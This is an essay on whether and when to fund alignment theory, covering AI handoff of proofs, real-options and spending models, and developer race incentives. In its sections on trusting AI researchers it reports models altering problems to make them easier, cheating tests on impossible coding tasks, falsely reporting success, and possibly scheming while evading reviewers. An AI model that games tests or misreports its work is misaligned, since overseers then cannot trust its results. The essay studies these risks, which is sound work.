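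Buzzard gives an example of an exact statement that is still wrong. One can write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The code compiles, but the claim is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that happened to be true would be harder to notice, because the proof would succeed.

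AI systems make such substitutions in practice. The models in *QED* sometimes altered a problem to make it easier, so its designers added a word-by-word comparison with the original. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Long definitions make the problem worse. The AI-written statement of the theorem classifying finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases.

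The Riemann proof did not have this difficulty because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Alignment theory has no comparable library, and researchers have not agreed on formal definitions of an honest answer or a catastrophic action.

A formal proof may also differ from the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. A developer who only wants to know whether a guarantee holds could accept this mismatch if the formal statement is right, but one who has to adapt the method to a different system needs the written argument, which the Lean check does not verify.

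*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Alignment theory contains both kinds.

| Part of the work | Example | What a machine can check | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Removing a factor from AISI's debate bound | The proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
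| Proving a goal impossible | Hardness results for robust bandits | The proof | Whether an easier goal would be enough |
| Finding a faster algorithm | ARC's estimates for random networks | Proofs of speed, and measured errors | Whether it will work on trained networks |
| Choosing definitions | What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour | What follows from a definition | Whether it captures the right idea |
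| Choosing the goal | What to align a model to | Very little | Almost everything |

*ARC's research agenda*, an assessment by a mathematician moving into AI safety, makes the same division between whether the agenda offers tractable mathematics and whether success would matter. AI can help a great deal with the first question but much less with the second.

Theorists cannot simply write the definitions themselves and leave the proofs to AI researchers, because each depends on the other. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matching sampling principle holds, roughly, that an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to do at least as well as sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* offers a first version of the principle and warns that it "does not quite make sense". Yet according to Winer, the principle and ideas like it led to many concrete research problems, and progress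 on those problems clarified ARC's aims, which led to further technical progress.

If people have to take part in every round of this cycle, they limit its speed. Suppose that choosing definitions takes a third of a 20-year programme and AI makes everything else instantaneous. The programme still takes 6.7 years. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, its chance of being ready in time rises from 1.8 to 26 percent, a large gain that theorists can begin to benefit from before any full handoff. The share of the work that AI cannot yet do matters more than how fast it does the rest. If choosing definitions took only a tenth of the 20 years, the chance would be 67 percent.

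### AI systems that already do alignment research

Searches found no published account from 2026 of an AI system producing a new result in alignment theory by itself, though there are cases in neighbouring fields.

In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that, in their experience in the theory of machine learning, AI tools can develop and write rigorous proofs from only a high-level sketch. Kosoy's agenda draws on the same field, so such tools can probably prove its technical lemmas. But a person still has to supply the sketch, which is a large part of the work in an immature theory.

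*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes empirical research by Claude agents, which searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on other models to reduce ten known alignment failures. Anthropic scored the agents by how far their methods moved a model towards a perfect result on a set of benchmarks, typically three to five for each failure. It excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and forbade Claude from copying its own alignment directly into the model. A separate monitoring agent read every proposed method before the research agents ran it.

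The agents succeeded at tasks for which people had already named the failure and chosen the benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. A theorist working on what to align a model to has no benchmark, so the agents' success is only weak evidence that AI could continue that part of the work.

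### Trusting the result

Haiku, one of Nesov's readers, had a simpler objection to the plan: the AI that people would want as a research assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. Kajus, another reader, was more sympathetic but noted that the plan depended entirely on whether people could trust the future AI.

This objection has a good answer for formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checking programs have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. People can use a theorem from an AI they do not trust if they chose its statement themselves and understand it.

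But developers will need more than theorems. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Somebody has to decide how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, and combine many findings like this into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI researchers is scheming.

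Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the test is about. Reviewers could also face more research than they can read, or arguments that no human can follow.

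The paper cites two figures for models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch much of this behaviour fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder tasks, where people could not.

A further risk in combining evidence is that several papers may share the same error. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong (again, invented numbers). If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on an assumption that had a 10 percent chance of being false, and would be wrong if it were, that chance would be at least 10 percent. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely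 to share assumptions.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and relativity undermined it. Alignment researchers might not be able to correct a mistake in time, because developers could deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

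For this reason f could even be negative. Suppose that 60 percent of the theories AI researchers complete are right, and that relying on a wrong one costs twice as much as a right one brings. If reviewers accept every right theory and 5 percent of the wrong ones, unfinished work keeps

0.6 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.56

of its finished value. If they accept half of the wrong ones, it keeps 0.2. If they accept 90 percent, it is worth −0.12, and it would have been better to leave AI researchers nothing to continue.

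Better oversight would raise f, but it is also an unfinished part of alignment theory. Debate, for example, might let a judge settle a hard question by examining one small step of an argument. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some small steps would still require difficult judgements, and that existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain answers that are correlated. So human theorists may have to finish some of this work before anyone can safely hand the rest to AI researchers.

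### What to prepare for a handoff

If AI is much better at proofs than at choosing definitions, the early years of an agenda should keep more of their value than the later ones. Suppose f climbs steadily to 0.3 over the first four years of a 20-year programme, while theorists settle the definitions and state the main problems, and then stays there. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the whole programme is worth 22 percent of V. If the theorists stop after four years and leave the rest to AI researchers, it is worth 21 percent, so the last sixteen years of human work add only about one percentage point.

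A funder who expects AI researchers to take over unfinished theory should prefer funding the first few years of several agendas to funding one to completion. The case for this is weaker if definitions keep changing as theorists work on the proofs, as seems to have happened at ARC. It also depends on theorists publishing their work. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme private, so few people could hand it to an AI now.

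More agendas are not always better. Charbel-Raphaël warned that a flawed agenda could do harm if AI researchers entrenched its mistakes, and suggested leaving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. Another of Nesov's readers, writing as Mis-Understandings, concluded that it is most important to prepare a framework for verifying an approach and information about whether it can work. A small example that ARC fully understood would provide some of both.

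Anyone can already give Kosoy's overview of the learning-theoretic agenda to an AI, so we can credit a new grant only with the increase in f it causes.

Nobody seems to have measured f, but researchers could try. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI agents the notes, code and drafts from the middle of a completed research project, and comparing how well the agents and people continue it. A second group of agents, given only the original question, would show how much these materials added. Kosoy and Pathak's work on bandits would be a suitable case for models whose training data ended before the paper appeared.

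## Spending now or waiting for cheaper research

If AI systems will soon be able to continue a line of theory at a fraction of today's cost, a funder might do better to keep the money until then. The funder faces input-cost uncertainty. Wages, computing prices and the abilities of AI change whether or not anyone funds alignment theory, so a funder can learn about prices just by waiting. But when there is a deadline, waiting also leaves less time for the research.

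### The value of waiting for a better price

Pindyck gives the example of a project that costs 3 today and pays a certain 3.2. Next period the cost will change to 2 or 4, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is zero. Investing now brings 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so it expects

0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6.

The NPV of investing now is positive, but the firm still does better to wait.

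Suppose that a project started now would finish in time, that advanced AI arrives before the next period with probability q, and that the research is worthless after that. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − q), so investing now is better only when q exceeds two-thirds. At a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, q reaches two-thirds only if the next period is at least 5.5 years away. Even if Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year applied every year, the funder should be willing to wait up to 2.7 years for the chance of a lower price.

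But this project barely pays for itself. If the payoff were 10, the firm would go ahead whether the cost turned out to be 2 or 4. Waiting would then be worth 7 × (1 − q) and investing now 7, so even a tiny chance of missing the deadline would be a reason to start now. The right to wait, like the right to stop a project, has value only if the news could change the decision. People who think alignment theory is worth many times its cost therefore have little reason to wait for news about the price, while those who think it is only just worth funding have a good reason to wait.

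In Pindyck's full model, the expected remaining cost rises and falls randomly as prices change. The table shows the highest expected cost at which the firm should invest, given a payoff of 10, maximum spending of 2 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent. In the last column, technical uncertainty is large enough that the standard deviation of the total cost, with prices fixed, equals its expected value.

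| Yearly volatility of prices | Threshold without technical uncertainty | Threshold with large technical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.93 | 13.77 |
| 10% | 6.61 | 10.17 |
| 20% | 4.95 | 7.57 |
| 40% | 2.89 | 4.38 |

Technical uncertainty favors spending now, while uncertainty about prices favors waiting. In Pindyck's model, price volatility of 20 percent, which he considered high for wages but low for copper or oil, more than cancels the effect of large technical uncertainty. Pindyck expected technical uncertainty to matter more in some R&D projects, but he was writing when people did the research. The price of research that AI can do might change by far more than 20 percent in a year.

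With no interest rate and no deadline, the firm in this model would never invest, because the price might always fall further. A deadline prevents this endless waiting. If the deadline arrives at a constant hazard rate, it has the same effect in the equations as a higher interest rate, so a hazard rate of 0.2 raises the effective rate from 5 to 25 percent. At that rate and without technical uncertainty, the threshold is about 6.5 with fixed prices and 5.1 with 20 percent price volatility, a drop of 22 percent. With no deadline, the same volatility lowers the threshold by 45 percent.

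### If AI makes research cheaper

Funders of alignment theory may expect prices to fall rather than drift at random. As an illustration, let K be the cost of a project, falling at a steady rate g, and let V be its expected payoff if work begins today, allowing for the chance that it fails or finishes too late. Waiting slightly longer saves money at the rate gK a year, but carries a risk, at the hazard rate h, of losing the whole net gain of V − K. The funder should start now if

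h × (V − K) > gK, which means V/K > 1 + g/h.

| Research cost halves every | Start now if V/K exceeds (h = 0.1) | Start now if V/K exceeds (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the first illustration of the option argument, research costing 1 had an expected payoff of 1.8. At a hazard rate of 0.2, a funder should postpone that research if its cost is falling by more than about 15 percent a year. This is awkward for the option argument, because research that is worth funding only because of the value of flexibility will often have a payoff close to its cost.

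The rule assumes that resources not used today will still be available later, which is true of money but not of a theorist's time. If a funder turns down a trained mathematician this year, the mathematician takes another job, and the funder cannot recover that year of work.

It also assumes that starting now means doing all the work at today's prices, but a team that starts now can adopt better AI tools as they appear. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of companies adopting AI, shows a similar trade-off. In the model, faster expected progress in AI can make a company less willing to adopt it fully today, mainly when a system installed now could not benefit much from later improvements. Under some conditions, faster progress also favours a small pilot over full adoption. For alignment theory, the pilot would be a small team that settles the definitions before AI takes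 over the proofs.

Serving customers, the alternative use of computing power spent on safety, may also become more valuable with time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the company moves a constant share of its computing power from customers to safety, the chance falls to 58 percent. If it makes most of that shift near the start, with the same total loss to customers, the chance falls to 51 percent. Shifting early works better because early safety knowledge reduces the danger throughout the rest of the period, and customers lose less while the models are still weak.

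Gan calculates that the advice to spend early could reverse only if safety research became more productive by over 5.5 percent a month and by more than 3.16-fold across the whole period. AI might raise productivity that much. In the same model, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast, and if safety research gained as much, delaying some of it might be better. Gan also assumes that each addition to safety knowledge reduces the danger at once, but a half-finished theory may not reduce it at all, so the advice better suits empirical safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which calculates when to pause AI development, finds that waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have faded, though general theory is less likely to fade.

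### What is worth doing early

Other things besides price change as a deadline approaches. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) describes five factors that make work more valuable at one time than another. The alignment theory examples in the table are not Ord's.

| Factor | Why timing matters | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | It is hard to see what a distant problem will require | Later work | MIRI's 2017 search for alternatives to gradient descent |
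| Course setting | A correction saves more effort if it comes sooner | Earlier work | Testing ARC's central bet on small trained networks |
| Self-improvement | New skills last for years | Earlier work | Training mathematicians in alignment |
| Growth | Early recruits can recruit others | Earlier work | Drawing economists and learning theorists into the field |
| Serial depth | Some steps have to follow others | Earlier work | Understanding learned structure before using it to estimate risk |

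Ord thought these effects could be large. Because of nearsightedness, specific research done in 2014 might have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. It might have addressed the wrong risk, for example, or somebody else might have done it anyway. But an hour spent building the field might produce a hundred hours of work later.

If research is worth ten times as much later, a funder should wait unless the chance that AI arrives first is above 90 percent. In 2014 that chance was small. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave even odds by 2050. He therefore recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, then on research into specific risks. He allowed for some early research, mainly to learn which risks were credible, to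 win academic respect and to keep donors interested.

That decade ended in 2024. By Ord's reasoning, the time for direct research has probably come, since his current median for transformative AI is 2038 and several forecasters expect it much sooner. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection now that researchers can study AI systems that already do advanced mathematics. The objection still applies to some extent because AI that arrives late may look quite different, but this difference matters less for an agenda as general as Kosoy's.

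### Work that must follow a sequence

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. He accepted it as a reason to start some research early but did not know how early, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

Serial work weakens the case for waiting because a funder cannot make up for lost time with more money. If a project consists of 40 independent proofs that each take one person a year, 40 people could start a year before the deadline and still finish. If each proof depends on the one before, hiring more people hardly helps.

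The choice therefore depends on whether AI makes research cheaper or makes each step faster. In an example with invented figures, a project has eight steps that must be done in order, and each takes people a year. From year 3 onwards, AI may speed up every remaining step. The hazard rate is 0.2.

| Speed-up of each step from year 3 | Started now: finished in | Started in year 3: finished in | Chance of being ready: now | Chance of being ready: year 3 |
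|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but much cheaper | 8 years | 11 years | 20% | 11% |
| 2 times | 5.5 years | 7 years | 33% | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 50% | 47% |

Waiting for AI nearly halves the chance of being ready if AI makes the work cheaper but no faster. If AI instead makes every step ten times faster, the first three years of human work save less than four months, so a funder loses little by waiting.

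Current evidence doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economists have overlooked the limits on doing research in parallel. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try out one round of improvements before designing the next. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks the number of people or AI systems that can usefully work on a problem at once depends on tools for dividing the work and combining the results, which also take research to develop.

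Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one AI tend to share the same biases, so adding more of them may produce little that is new. He calls the strength of these limits an important but barely studied empirical question.

Trammell discusses research on AI capabilities, where weeks-long training runs cause some of the delay. Theorists seldom wait for training runs, and an AI that thinks faster can work through a sequence of arguments faster. The slow part of alignment theory is more likely to be repeatedly revising definitions, which people still have to judge, so it makes sense to begin that work first.

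Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, gave similar advice in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin. The leading companies plan to turn much of their AI labour towards safety once AI begins to automate AI research. Cotra thinks people should concentrate until then on work that inherently has a long lead time.

### A spending model from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to turn considerations like these into a yearly budget. In their model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research includes knowledge, skilled people, and safe AI models the funder could deploy.

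If x is the yearly spending on research in millions of dollars, the stock of research R changes at the rate

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R.

The second term means research loses 3 percent of its value each year as it becomes outdated. The exponent of 0.3 means doubling the spending raises output by only 23 percent, so spending a sum evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in one year, before interest and depreciation. These diminishing returns are the model's main penalty for leaving research until late. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns, loses half its value in 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

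Research and influence together determine preparedness, S. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and a sets how steeply the chance rises. The curve is S-shaped. The same increase in preparedness that raises the chance from 10 to 23 percent would raise it from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 0.1 to 0.27 percent. The funder maximises

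∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

which is the chance of success at each possible arrival date, weighted by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent, allows for other disasters that could make the work irrelevant.

The table shows the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer thought the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year.

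| Chance of success if AGI came at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 percent a year and concluded that it was too low. When the problem is hard, the best spending rate depends most on AI timelines. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. If it is likely to take until 2050, the funder can let the money grow first.

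These figures depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending only about five minutes thinking about some of them. Allowing for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once lowered the best constant spending rate to 4–6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. That is still above what funders were spending, but far below 35 percent.

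#### A warning before arrival

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", an event after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the alarm came six months ahead and the funder spent 10 percent of the remaining money in that time, the discounted chance of success was 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money spent, it was 56 percent higher. The prospect of a warning also raised the optimal rate of spending before it.

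Neither percentage is reliable. Trammell noticed that the value of late spending depended on the units of money. The model raises spending to one power before the alarm and a different power after it, so counting in dollars rather than millions of dollars changes the comparison. Cook later accepted that this part of the model was flawed but had not recalculated the results. This problem does not affect the main spending rates, which assume no alarm.

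Cook expected money to buy very little extra research in the last months, because only a few people, perhaps inside one company, would have the necessary access. Existing research would help those people go further. If that is right, theory finished or half-finished before a warning would be worth more than money saved for the warning period, unless the money could buy AI researchers.

#### Betting on long timelines

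Cook and Corlouer found that if a funder expects AGI soon but thinks nothing can be done in time, saving the money for the less likely case in which AGI comes late is only occasionally the best plan. For saving to be best, the chance of success has to be very low at first but rise steeply once preparedness reaches a level that the funder could attain in a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence must either remain affordable or not matter much. In their example, the chance of success if AGI came at once was 0.1 percent.

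Funding slow alignment theory now is another way to bet on long timelines. The model leaves this out by assuming that every dollar of research adds to preparedness immediately. If the research has to be done in sequence, funding it now can be a better bet than saving, because money saved until 2035 could not buy ten years of such work by 2038. Saved money, though, could pay for whatever turns out to be most useful.

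### What has changed since 2022

The recommended spending rates are based on conditions in October 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety, out of an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that $32.3 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished the next month when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In their model, halving the initial money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 percent. It also tends to lower the best spending rate, because a poorer funder must save longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

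Money has since come from other sources. Cook and Corlouer estimate that all spending on AI safety research up to 2022 totaled roughly $198 million. Resolution's 2026 grant alone could reach $160 million. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimates that safety spending had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work.

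Donors who hold such shares could have much more to give later if AI keeps improving, but the shares would probably rise fastest in the scenarios that leave the least time to use the money. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, questions whether more capital will be useful in 2028 or 2029, because it takes years to train people and build credible organisations. The post argues that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late.

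Timelines have shortened too. The shortest case in Cook and Corlouer's main table had a median of 2030, and Lifland and colleagues now think that top-expert-dominating AI could well arrive before 2028. By itself, this would favour spending faster than in the model's 2030 case. But governments and AI companies now pay for a good deal of safety research, and Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it ignores other people's research. A funder's timing matters less when others will do more of the research anyway. This objection is weaker for alignment theory, which attracts less of this outside money than work on current models.

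### Why a similar model recommends less

Michael Dickens modeled the same question in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and got much lower rates. In his model, a single funder again divides money between safety research and investment, and both the date of AGI and the amount of research required are uncertain. Humanity survives if the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies.

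| Median arrival | Best spending in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Both models therefore imply faster spending when timelines are short. They differ on the amount largely because they value leftover money differently. In Dickens's model, the funder can spend leftover money on other good things once AGI has arrived safely, and values it by its logarithm. Suppose, for illustration, that the funder has 100 units of money. Surviving with all of it is worth ln 100 = 4.6, and surviving with half is worth ln 50 = 3.9. The funder would spend half only if doing so raised the chance of survival by at least 18 percent, for example from 50 to 59 percent. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money has no value, so the funder would spend it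 for any improvement in the chance of survival, however small.

An earlier version of Dickens's model also ignored leftover money, and it recommended spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens changed this because he thought the result was trivial if the funder had nothing else to buy. That is a fair point about a donor with many causes, but it is less persuasive for a budget already set aside for preventing a catastrophe, since humanity's survival should not be worth much less because a foundation has half as much money. Cook now thinks money will most likely be useless after AGI, which would favour giving faster.

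The second important difference is how quickly money becomes research. Dickens assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so spending late carries no penalty. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a rushed programme produces much less research for the same money. Dickens listed his assumption among the unrealistic ones, and it is badly wrong for serial theory.

Its effect is clearest in a variant that Dickens tried in reply to a reader who thought skilled labour was scarcer than money. In this variant, the median arrival date for AGI was 2050, and the available labour started at 1 percent of the amount required and could grow by 20 percent a year. The best plan was to spend the years until 2050 expanding the workforce and then begin research, although there would be an even chance of AGI arriving before anyone had done any. Dickens was unsure whether this version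 treated labour correctly.

The gap between the two models is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Dickens's 5 percent for the shortest timeline is within the 4–6 percent that Cook and Corlouer's model gives as the best constant rate when most of its inputs are uncertain. A funder can't use either result to decide how to divide the money between theory and experiments.

### What better timelines are worth

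If the best rate of spending depends on AI timelines, better forecasts might be worth paying for. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder would gain from them. He used a short timeline (median 2027) and a medium one (median 2039), calculated the best spending schedule for each, and then calculated how well that schedule would perform if the other timeline were correct.

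According to Cook's summary, a funder who switched from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones would gain 40 percent by changing schedule, while a funder who switched the other way would gain 20 percent. His worked example shows the opposite pattern.

| Correct timeline | Discounted chance of success with the short-timeline schedule | With the medium-timeline schedule | Gain from using the right one |
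|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's analysis agrees with the example, since it finds the greatest gains for people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines. They spend too much early and have little left when AGI doesn't arrive. The summary probably reverses the two directions.

Only people who change their minds almost completely get these gains. Cook found that a change of less than 10 percentage points in a funder's confidence made almost no difference, and that even a move from 40 to 60 percent mattered little. Someone who gives each timeline a 50 percent chance can get an average of 0.175 by following the medium schedule. Learning for certain which timeline was correct would raise this to 0.193, so no forecast could improve the average by more than about 10 percent. Forecasters disagree widely in late 2026, and few funders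 should be close to certain of either view, so another modest revision to a forecast would probably help little in deciding how fast to spend.

Responding to news about timelines could be worth more for deciding what to fund than for deciding how much to spend. Cook's funder responds only by changing the amounts spent on research and influence each year. A funder of alignment theory can also switch from a 15-year programme to a three-year one.

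## Whether developers would use a result, and when it could do harm

The holder of a stock option decides whether to exercise it, but with alignment theory, a charity or a government usually pays for the research and an AI company decides whether to use the result. A funder can therefore choose the right programme at the right time and still get nothing if the company doesn't use the result.

### What use costs a developer

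A developer that adopts a new alignment method may have to retrain an existing model, accept a slower or less capable one, and release it later. Retraining also uses chips that could be serving customers.

The developer adopts the method only if b > c, where b is the developer's private gain from using it and c is the total of these costs. This condition does not include the public gain. If b is 7 and c is 8, the developer will not use the method, whether the world would gain 20 or 20,000 from it, and the funder's option is worthless.

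In the first example of the option argument, adopting a result cost 8 and brought a benefit of 20, which made the project worth +0.8. That figure assumed the developer would weigh the whole benefit. A developer who captures less than 40 percent of it will refuse to adopt the result, and the funder then loses the research budget of 1. If three companies each count a third of the benefit, or 6.7, none of them will adopt the result, because adoption costs each of them 8.

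The funder could make up the difference here with a subsidy of 1.4, which it would pay only in the 15 percent of cases where the research succeeds and developers need it. Once someone has found a solution, the funder can also specify exactly what it is paying a company to use. The size of the subsidy is the harder problem, since few funders could compensate a leading company for losing its lead.

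Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates how much an extra month of delay, taken by every company, would have to lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe before a company accepted it. Three companies bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. If each counted only its own share of the hazard, the required reduction would be 0.75 points. If they also competed for commercial leadership, it would be 8.3 points. A method that delayed every company by a month and lowered the hazard by 2 points would therefore be well worth using for the industry as a whole, but none of the competing companies would use it. Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce an assumed pace of development, so the 8.3 figure is illustrative rather than measured.

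Companies that are behind may be the least willing to pay for an alignment method. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves earned players more and brought faster progress, but made them more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe moves. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models rival states. In their model, a state that is behind cuts corners if it is close enough to the leader and hostile enough. A company with a comfortable lead is probably the most likely to use an expensive alignment method.

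### A race that catastrophe does not slow

Option theory normally says that great uncertainty is a reason to wait. David Tan, a finance researcher, asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead. In Tan (2025), *The Suicide Region*, two players race to deploy AGI. The chance that it is aligned depends on τ, the time spent on safety research before deployment:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ).

Here λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance reaches 63 percent after five years of research and rises by only 23 percentage points over the next five.

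Let V be the value of aligned AGI, I the cost of deploying it, S the follower's share of the prize, and D the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is misaligned. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys once leading pays better than following. The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the player deploys when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

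The size of the catastrophe no longer enters the calculation. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. The table uses invented numbers, with π at 0.8, I at 10 and the whole prize going to the leader.

| Value of AGI at which | D = 200 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A racing player deploys | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader breaks even | 62.5 | 512.5 |
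| The two players together break even | 112.5 | 1,012.5 |

Waiting regains its value if misalignment imposes a loss on the leader that the follower does not bear. Tan finds that when the leader takes the whole prize, this private liability must be at least 2D, because each of the two players loses D. In the first column, a liability of 400 would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 112.5, as would guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize.

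Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that the leader post it before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. He concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of such a catastrophe, and considers the rule more useful for disasters that people would survive. Even twice the cost of the disaster (2D) is too low if anyone outside the race gets hurt, because Tan's calculation counts only the two racers' losses.

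The result depends on what a player believes will happen if it holds back. Tan compares leading only with following a rival who deploys anyway, at the same level of risk, and doesn't consider the case where both wait. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that respond to each other. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, and both are known to be rational, they stop by the time the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit. If they are slow to detect a stop, or have little trust in each other, they may race until a disaster occurs.

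A second model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and resume while safety advances at a rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms level with the safety frontier both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

effective hazard > (1 − g) × the growth rate of profits when both race.

If profits would grow by 10 percent a year, raising g from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed from 8 to 2 percent a year. Faster safety research makes restraint cheaper because firms that hold themselves to its pace give up less growth. Alignment theory is therefore useful even before anyone builds a system with it, but firms have to see each other's progress, which is harder when they keep models internal.

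Tan also gives the players no way to make their AGI safer except by waiting. If they can adopt a better method, the size of the catastrophe, D, matters again. Suppose AGI is worth 50, D is 200, and a method would raise the leader's chance of alignment from 80 to 90 percent but cause a delay in which a rival with an 80 percent chance of alignment might deploy first. The leader should adopt the method if the chance of being overtaken is below 45 percent, compared with 14 percent if D were zero. The prospect of a shared catastrophe may not persuade developers to wait, but it still gives them a selfish reason to use a method that makes catastrophe less likely.

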